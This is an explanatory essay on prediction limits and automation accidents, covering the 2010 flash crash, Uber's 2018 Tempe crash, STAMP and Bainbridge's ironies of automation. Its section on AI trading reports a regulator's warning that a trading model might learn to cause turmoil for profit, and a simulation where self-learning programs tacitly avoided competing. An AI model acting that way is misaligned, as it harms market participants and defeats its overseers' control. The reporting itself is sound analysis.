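Prediction can be difficult even when nobody sees the forecast. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict what had happened to children and their households by the time the children were 15. The teams used data from a long-running study of more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between birth and age nine. They also received the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest. Salganik and more than a hundred co-authors published the results in 2020.

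The six outcomes included school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation a model explains. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and predicting every case perfectly scores 1. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best machine-learning entries.

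A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, so the teams' failure did not prove that life outcomes are unpredictable. In 2023 Danish and American researchers published life2vec, a model similar in design to a language model and trained on official health, work and income records for millions of people in Denmark. They tested it on people aged 35 to 65, about half of whom had died within the next four years. It was right about whether a person had died roughly 78% of the time, which was clearly better than earlier models.

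That figure is less impressive in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of the people die. If 100 out of 10,000 people will die and the model is right 78% of the time about both groups, it will correctly flag 78 of those who die and wrongly flag 2,178 of those who survive. Only about one in 29 of the people it flags will die. Death also tends to follow recorded illness, whereas a job loss may depend on an employer's decision that doesn't appear in any record of the worker's past.

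In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families from the American study to find out why the predictions had failed. Some important events had happened after the survey, and the survey had not asked about others. Lundberg's team concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

### When totals are easier to predict

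Totals are often predictable even when single outcomes are not, and they may matter more. If 10,000 families each have a 5% chance of eviction and their risks are independent, about 500 will lose their homes, and the total will fall between 455 and 545 about 95% of the time. A city could plan its housing budget quite well without knowing which families will be evicted.

The Music Lab results partly support this objection. Nobody could have known which songs would succeed in a particular world, but the level of inequality between songs was about the same in all eight worlds of the second experiment. The older participants in the repeat experiment produced a similar level of inequality, although they liked different songs. For example, the ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

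Totals can also change. When the researchers switched from the grid to the sorted list, the typical Gini coefficient rose from about 0.34 to 0.50, while the songs' average ranks barely changed. The size of Granovetter's riot is a total, and it can jump from one to 100 when one person changes. Errors cancel out in a total only if the cases are mostly independent. If a recession raised every family's risk of eviction from 5% to 8%, the city would have 800 evictions instead of 500.

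Even a reliable total is little help to someone who cannot tolerate individual failures. Salganik and Watts cite an estimate that major record labels lose money on 90% of the artists they sign, and the labels can stay in business because the hits pay for the rest. NASA could not run the shuttle this way, because no number of successful flights would make up for the loss of a crew.

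## The stock market flash crash, 2010

Trading programs on a financial exchange influence one another within fractions of a second, whereas people's choices in the Music Lab did so over weeks. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered most of that loss within half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down nearly 1,000 points, but it closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

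The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their staff published a joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, that September. Their explanation did not depend on any machine breaking down.

### The sell order and the five-second pause

The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract was worth roughly $50,000. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall.

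Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., buy orders in the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. A mutual fund company then set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The New York Times identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas, as quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that also reprints the joint report's summary.

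The company used a program designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. On an earlier occasion, the company had combined selling by hand with programs that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade rapidly and seldom hold much for long. They soon held about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual maximum, and began selling too.

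| Time (US Eastern) | Events in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3%; fast traders sell about 2,000 of their contracts |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level; the exchange's computer pauses trading |
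| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

The exchange had programmed the pause to prevent a chain of automatic sell orders from moving the price by more than 6 index points, a little over half a percent. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price. Buyers returned, though we can't know whether they would have done so without the pause.

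The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the pause came. It sold the other 40,000 over about the next six minutes, at more than twice its earlier rate, while the price was rising. The size of the order therefore can't explain the crash by itself, and the number of people willing to buy also mattered.

### How trading volume misled the program

A program that sells in proportion to trading volume relies on the assumption that a busier market can absorb more sales. That is usually reasonable, but fast traders can raise volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then add another 10,000 trades a minute, volume doubles to 20,000 and the program sells 1,800, even though there are no new buyers who want to keep the contracts.

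The program's own sales can feed this process. If fast traders resell each contract *k* times within a minute, every contract that the program sells adds 1 + *k* trades to the count, and so 0.09 × (1 + *k*) contracts to its next minute's sales. With 10,000 other trades a minute:

- If *k* is 0, the added amount is 0.09, and the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute.
- If *k* is 5, it is 0.54, and the program settles at about 1,960.
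- If *k* is above about 10, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the program keeps speeding up until it has nothing left to sell.

The record shops' forecasts had the same kind of threshold. The calculation here ignores price, as the program did. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) makes the same link between the fast traders' volume and the program's speed, and the regulators also found that the program sold faster as volume rose. A rule to sell more slowly when the price fell would have weakened the loop.

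### Shares for a penny

Arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between markets, spread the fall in prices from futures to shares. They bought cheap E-minis and sold the companies' shares or SPY, a fund that holds the whole index. This trading normally keeps prices in the two markets aligned, but the same tight coupling let the disturbance spread between them in seconds.

At about 2:45 many share-trading firms' programs stopped automatically, because the firms had set them to pause after any sudden price move so that a person could check what was happening. Each firm had good reason to do this, but the same fall triggered many of the pauses, so many buyers withdrew at the same time. Staff then had to work out whether their data were wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed trading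 but offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market altogether.

Meanwhile sell orders kept arriving, many from small investors who had placed "stop-loss" orders, which turn into orders to sell at any price once a share falls to a chosen level. Exchanges required firms known as market makers to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. Firms that did not want to trade met this rule with "stub quotes" at absurd prices, such as an offer to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000. Once the serious buyers had gone, the computers matched sell orders with the offers to buy at one cent.

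Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

The order program, the arbitrageurs, the automatic pauses and the stub quotes all behaved as intended, so the crash fits Perrow's definition of a normal accident only if their design counts as the failure.

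### The argument over causes

Among investors changing their longer-term positions, sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net and buyers bought only about 50,000 between 2:32 and 2:45. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales, more than the gap between the two. If everyone else had behaved the same without it, purchases and sales would have roughly balanced. But some of the other sellers were probably reacting to the falling price, so this calculation may understate or overstate their independent role.

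Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". CME Group, which owned the futures exchange, disputed that its market had failed. It pointed out that between about 2:45 and 2:50 the E-mini's price sometimes moved only a fifth as much within a minute as SPY's did, and inferred that more orders were waiting in the futures market. But most of that period came after the exchange's own pause in trading, and at 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders for the E-mini were worth slightly less than those for SPY.

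Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. In the version published in 2017, they found that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change when prices collapsed, but the slower market makers' pattern did. Together, these intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

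Earlier versions of the paper sounded more critical of the fast traders. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in 2011 that these firms had not triggered the crash but had made it worse, and in 2014 that the firms had contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others. The findings are compatible, because quickly passing contracts on can be destructive when buyers are scarce, even though it does little harm when plenty of investors are waiting to buy.

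Other researchers disagree about the details. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund company's program placed no orders for immediate sale, but Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half were. They also suggested that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. David Easley and colleagues found signs that trading was already unusually one-sided hours earlier, which would make the order less of a sudden shock.

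In April 2015 the US government blamed Navinder Sarao, whom the joint report had not mentioned. It charged him with "spoofing", or placing orders he meant to cancel in order to mislead other traders about the market. Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London. Prosecutors alleged that on 6 May his orders at times made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020.

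Navinder Sarao's guilty plea established that he had broken the law, but not that he had caused the crash. He switched off his main spoofing program at about 2:40, before the steepest fall, and he had spoofed on many other days without causing a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the trading in 2017 and judged it highly unlikely that he was responsible. His orders may still have made other traders warier that afternoon. The regulators' account, in which a badly designed order hit a market with too few buyers, is still better supported.

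### Trading halts and the morning of 24 August 2015

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC introduced "circuit breakers", automatic trading halts for individual shares, and it soon banned stub quotes. A more elaborate system, Limit Up-Limit Down, replaced the first circuit breakers in 2013. It sets a price band around each security's average price over the past five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. All trading in a security stops for at least five minutes if the best offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band, or the best offer to buy stays at the top, for 15 seconds.

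The halts worked well when problems affected a single share. Their first market-wide test came on 24 August 2015, after prices had fallen sharply overseas. In *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a study for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 1,278 halts that day, including 1,061 in exchange-traded funds and similar products. A typical day had 39 halts in total.

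An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that trades like a share. Market makers work out what the basket is worth and buy the fund when it is too cheap, while selling the shares inside it to limit their risk. When those shares stop trading, market makers cannot reliably value the basket or sell the shares. On 24 August many of them therefore bought less or withdrew. The funds fell further and were halted too. Nearly 20% of these products fell more than 20% below their previous close at some point, compared with fewer than 5% of NYSE-listed shares.

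Some of the halts also kept prices from recovering. The bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, so a fund could fall from $100 to $90 without a halt. After 9:45 it could rise only about 5%, to $94.50, before reaching the top of its band. Over 60% of the day's halts stopped a price from rising, and most of those came after 9:45.

Other safeguards also interfered with each other. The rules required a 15-minute market-wide pause if the S&P 500 index fell 7%. SPY, the fund that tracks it, fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2%, so the pause was not triggered. According to the SEC staff summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index used Friday's closing price for any NYSE share that had not yet opened there. NYSE staff were opening shares slowly to keep trading orderly, and by 9:35 they had opened only 38% of the exchange's S&P 500 companies.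 Yet market makers said they held back partly because they feared a market-wide pause, which could have left them unable to sell what they had just bought.

Market makers also feared that exchanges would cancel trades, as they had in 2010. Suppose a firm buys shares of a fund at $96.00 and sells them at $96.10. If the exchange later cancels only the purchase, when the price is $103, the firm has to buy again to cover its sale and loses $6.90 a share instead of making ten cents. Exchanges cancelled very few trades that day, but market makers could not have known that when they set their prices.

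It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from the halts. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the fund halts to a surge in trading as buyers withdrew, so the halts were partly a symptom. Wilson and colleagues relied heavily on interviews, and their exchange had an interest in playing down its own slow openings. But they had a good counterexample to the claim that slow openings caused the low fund prices. The fund QQQ held only shares that had opened on time at 9:30, yet it traded well below the value of those shares until 9:37.

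### Repairing the halts

Regulators and exchanges kept the halts but changed several of the rules:

- In July 2016 they changed how the first band of the day was set. If a security had no opening trade, the exchanges had centred the band on the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers, which could be wildly wrong. The SEC (2016) had them use the previous day's closing price instead.
- In January 2017 the SEC approved longer halts. Before this, as the NYSE's *Amendment 12 Overview* explains, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the security's main exchange had not managed to reopen it. Under the new rule, set out in the Federal Register (2017), they have to wait for the main exchange.
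- In 2019 the SEC removed the doubled bands at the opening, in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

The NYSE itself stopped accepting stop-loss orders, although brokers could still offer them.

The 2016 change made halts less common in securities with no opening trade, but as a side effect, "straddle states" partly replaced them. In a straddle state, the best offer to buy or sell lies outside the band, so nobody can accept it, but no halt begins. According to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017), between August 2014 and December 2016 about 141 straddle states a day lasted five minutes or more. They mostly affected thinly traded securities, and over three quarters passed without a trade, so they were a much smaller problem than the halts they replaced.

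In 2026 the SEC also approved price bands for overnight trading, this time before several exchanges began offering it.

### AI trading programs with shared models

The 2010 program followed a simple fixed rule. Regulators now worry about programs that learn their own rules, especially if many firms get their models or data from the same few suppliers. A mistake in a shared model could make all those firms sell at once, a common-cause failure like those that defeat backup warning channels.

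In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also said that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. The committee presented both as future risks, not as events it had observed. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked much of the data they needed.

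The observed evidence is more about the conditions for such a crash than the crash itself. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, financial firms said that a third of their AI uses came from outside suppliers, and three companies made up 44% of the model suppliers they named. Only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey covered all of finance, including customer service and fraud detection, so it doesn't show how many trading programs share a model. The International Monetary Fund found in 2024 that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. Frequent trading could add to turmoil, but it doesn't show that these funds sell at the same time.

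Simulations have produced mixed results. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) put self-learning programs into an artificial market. The programs learned to avoid competing hard with one another and earned higher profits, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. At the Federal Reserve, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) had language models repeat classic laboratory experiments on herding. The models relied more on their own information and copied the crowd less than human subjects had, though they herded more when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit.

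That second result is only partly reassuring. In such experiments each trader gets its own private clue, so herds form mainly when traders copy one another. Real firms using the same model and data feed could all make the same mistake without watching one another. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed for an AI-driven market shock.

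## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk (KPBS, 2019). She was the first pedestrian known to have died after being hit by a self-driving car. Uber's test cars relied on a person to act in an emergency, but at 45 mph that person might have only a second or two. When share prices collapsed in May 2010, many trading programs also relied on people, but they stopped automatically so that a person could check what was happening.

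The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash. The driving system had reported no sensor or software failure (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving system, made up of radars, cameras, a lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and software. The system could drive only on routes that Uber had mapped. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and keep their hands close to the wheel and a foot above the brake.

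The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and usually gave it a goal typical of that class, such as driving along its lane. But whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. It gave no goal to "other" objects and treated them as standing still.

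Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right, at an almost constant angle to the road.

| Seconds before impact | What the software calculated | What the car and operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects a vehicle, not in the car's path | Car at 44 mph; operator has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then back and forth between vehicle and unknown; either still or driving along the next lane | |
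| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle; first still, then riding along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer works; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, still in the path | Alarm sounds; software plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |
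| 0.7 after impact | | Operator brakes |

The plan to pass on the right would have taken the car towards the side Herzberg was walking to. The software could have used her earlier positions to work out that she was crossing the road, but it kept deleting them.

The system also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing a road outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it classified someone as a pedestrian and tracked them continuously, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Yet other people at Uber had thought about jaywalkers. Trainee operators practised with motorised pedestrian dummies on a closed track, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

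### Why the car did not brake

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for something that isn't there may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The investigators did not say how many of these followed sudden braking.

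During the delay, the software checked the hazard again and the operator could take over, but no alarm sounded. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, although hard braking might have meant an injury instead of a death.

Removing the delay would not have prevented the crash. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, reaching the permitted maximum of 7 would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 were left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car braking immediately under this limit would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the limit, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The larger problem was how late the software recognised the danger.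 In Uber's own simulation, its revised software, which keeps an object's earlier positions, started braking more than four seconds before the time of impact and avoided the crash.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake unit had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the company had a reputation to protect, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to make the systems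 compatible.

### One operator instead of two

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

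Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to one person and used the freed staff to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, had two operators in each car, according to Fortune (2019). A second person working on a laptop might also have missed Herzberg, but would probably have noticed a colleague watching television.

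A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

The decisions to delay the brakes, switch off Volvo's system, remove the second person and leave the recordings unwatched were all much safer if the operator was watching the road. Her inattention was therefore a common-cause failure, and it left the car with almost no protection.

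Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report. Of the three meanings of "unpredictable", "unheeded" fits the crash better than "unimagined". The journalist Amir Efrati reported in The Information in December 2018 that an Uber manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives days before the crash. Miller wrote that the test cars were routinely damaged in accidents and that several operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. He had identified the weakness that the crash depended on, though he did not predict the crash itself.

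### Safety as a control problem

Perrow would ask how the parts of such a system interact and how much slack it has. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson asked instead who or what was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, and why they did not. She called her theory STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

She begins by distinguishing safety from reliability. A valve is reliable if it does what its specification requires, which an engineer can test on a workbench. Its safety depends on the plant around it. In one of her examples, the programmers of a computer at an English chemical plant were told to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls unchanged if any fault occurred. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. But the catalyst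 had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. Every part worked as specified, yet the water stayed at a low flow, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

STAMP describes such accidents with a few ideas:

- A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. In Tempe, the hazard was a car too close to a person in its path to stop in time.
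- A *safety constraint* is a limit that keeps the system out of that state, for example that the car must always leave itself room to stop.
- A *controller* enforces the constraint by giving commands. It may be a program, a person or an organisation.
- A *process model* is the controller's picture of what it controls. For software, this may be a set of stored values; for a person, it is a mental model.
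- *Feedback* keeps the picture up to date. If the feedback is missing or wrong, a controller that works perfectly can still give a dangerous command.

Leveson arranges the controllers in levels, each setting limits on the one below and receiving information from it, and calls this arrangement the control structure. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that this approach suits software better than older methods, which look for failed components. Software doesn't wear out, and it usually contributes to accidents by doing what its developers intended in a situation they had made wrong assumptions about.

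### From the driving software to the state government

The control structure for Uber's tests had at least five levels.

| Controller | Means of control | Flaw in its picture | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Steering and brakes | Herzberg was a new object after each change of class | Her earlier positions |
| Operator | Taking over the car | Apparently, that the car could manage without her | A warning when the emergency began |
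| Uber's managers | Staffing, rules, software limits | One operator would stay attentive | Regular review of the recordings |
| State of Arizona | Allowing or stopping tests | A person in the car was protection enough | Any application or safety plan |
| Federal regulator | Vehicle safety standards | Companies would follow voluntary guidance | Compulsory safety reports |

Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management, and was therefore responsible both for getting the tests done and for deciding when they were too risky.

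Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission. On 1 March 2018, the governor began requiring a written statement from companies whose cars had nobody inside. Uber did not have to submit anything because its cars had operators. California required a permit for all such testing. Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there had one by the time of the NTSB report. The state had sent each company's first application back for more information. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 any other company could still test there as Uber had.

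The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, invited companies to submit safety reports but did not evaluate the reports. Only 16 companies had submitted one by late 2019, while 62 had permits to test in California. In 2021 the agency began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which gave it better feedback, but only after a crash had happened.

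Feedback can also encourage the wrong behaviour. California required companies to report how often their self-driving systems disengaged, meaning the software or operator ended automated driving. The safety researchers Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk warned that a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when it should give up control.

### Four kinds of unsafe control action

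Analysts using STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance, check each command in the control structure for four ways it could be unsafe. The Tempe crash includes examples of all four.

1. *The controller does not give a command that safety requires.* The software did not brake hard, and the operator did not brake at all before the impact. At a higher level, Arizona did not ask Uber for a safety plan.
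2. *It gives a command that creates a hazard.* When Uber's system took over the driving, it also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking.
3. *It gives the right command at the wrong time.* The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. A person typically needs a second or more to react to one.
4. *It stops a command too soon or continues it too long.* The software suppressed braking for a full second while Herzberg remained in the car's path. Uber's managers also withdrew the second operator before they had another reliable way of keeping the first one attentive.

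Engineers could have asked these questions before the first test drive, and they can ask them about an AI agent too. They could have asked the second question, what happens if the Volvo's braking is off when somebody steps into the road, without imagining a woman with a bicycle on Mill Avenue.

The theory is less convincing as an explanation of past accidents. With hindsight, an investigator can describe almost any accident as "inadequate control", so it is hard to think of one that would count against STAMP. STAMP also doesn't provide probabilities. Leveson judges risk by how strongly the controls enforce the constraints, so a company with fifty weak controls may not know which to fix first. A better test is whether engineers who use her method find more real hazards before accidents happen than engineers who use older methods. Leveson wrote in 2026 that scientific comparisons of this kind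 were only beginning.

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows what can happen when a controller's designers expect too much of the people who have to correct it. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. A program called MCAS was meant to push the aircraft's nose down if it rose too high, but it relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. US accident investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement alone, without the alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, so before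 the first crash most pilots did not know it existed. Unlike in Tempe, a part gave false information, but in both cases the final safeguard depended on a person reacting as the designers had assumed.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor backups for machines. The paper dealt mainly with factories and power stations whose operators watched automatic controls from a control room.

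Designers often automate a task because they think people are slow and unreliable. But they cannot automate everything, so they leave people with whatever was too difficult to program. This usually means watching the machine and taking over if it goes wrong. Bainbridge pointed out several problems with this arrangement:

- People cannot watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. She cited experiments suggesting that even highly motivated people manage about half an hour.
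- Skills fade without practice. An operator who used to be an expert may have become a beginner by the time the machine needs help.
- Emergencies require more skill than ordinary operation, because something unusual has happened and the operator has to work out what it is.
- An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Operators who worked by hand used to arrive early for a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.
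- The automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice in normal work. Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short time on each shift, or practise on simulators, though she recognised that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. She also warned that the first automated plants benefited from operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have that experience.

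Her point about attention applies to the Tempe crash. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operator had made 73 of those trips. If an emergency this serious arose once in 50,000 trips, the operator would have had about a 1 in 700 chance of meeting one. The operator's experience on that route suggested that looking away was harmless. The NTSB called her behaviour a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails.

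This may not be the whole explanation. The operator's phone started streaming at 9:16, a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she had decided to have the show on from the start and did not lose concentration gradually during that drive. Complacency could explain why that seemed safe to her, but some people also watch their phones in cars that cannot drive themselves. She needed only to look up and brake, so the crash is not evidence for Bainbridge's argument about fading skills.

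### Do people lose skills that machines take over?

Pilots seem to lose some skills more easily than others, and thinking ahead is the part of the job they can most easily stop doing without noticing. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

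The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once they had the tool, they used it for only some patients. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

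| | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

In the examinations without AI, the detection rate dropped by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That would mean about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000 examinations. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who get used to AI may become less focused and less careful when they work without it.

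The study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes may have caused some of the drop. The number of examinations rose by about 74%, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The doctors may also have used AI for different kinds of patients. AI usually raises the detection rate in randomised trials, but the last row of the table shows that the rate with AI was lower here than the earlier rate without it. This suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed as well. Three months may also be too short to tell a lasting loss of skill from a temporary lapse in attention. The result justifies a randomised trial, but it does not yet establish that AI made these doctors worse.

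There is also randomised evidence on a related problem, in which people fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group was not significantly faster, and on a quiz afterwards, without AI, it averaged 50% while the others averaged 67%. The programmers had less than two hours with the library, so the experiment can't show how they would have done after months of work. But it supports Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of operators, who have to supervise work they never learned to do.

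### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there as contributing factors. Tests found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, and the investigators thought it might have affected her judgement.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. Her lawyers argued that she had only been listening to the show and had been looking at work messages on another phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

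In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson objects to ranking causes this way. She writes, "Blame is not an engineering concept; it is a legal or moral one." An accident has many necessary conditions, and she sees no objective basis for calling one of them the cause and the rest contributory. Investigators often stop at the operator because it is hard to trace the chain of events back through a person's mind. They may then miss the conditions that would lead another person to do the same thing.

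The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human in an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, which protects the technology and its makers. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human is held responsible because they are visible and have an official duty to intervene, even if the designers have left them little real control. One of her examples was Three Mile Island, where the operators took much of the blame for acting on misleading instruments.

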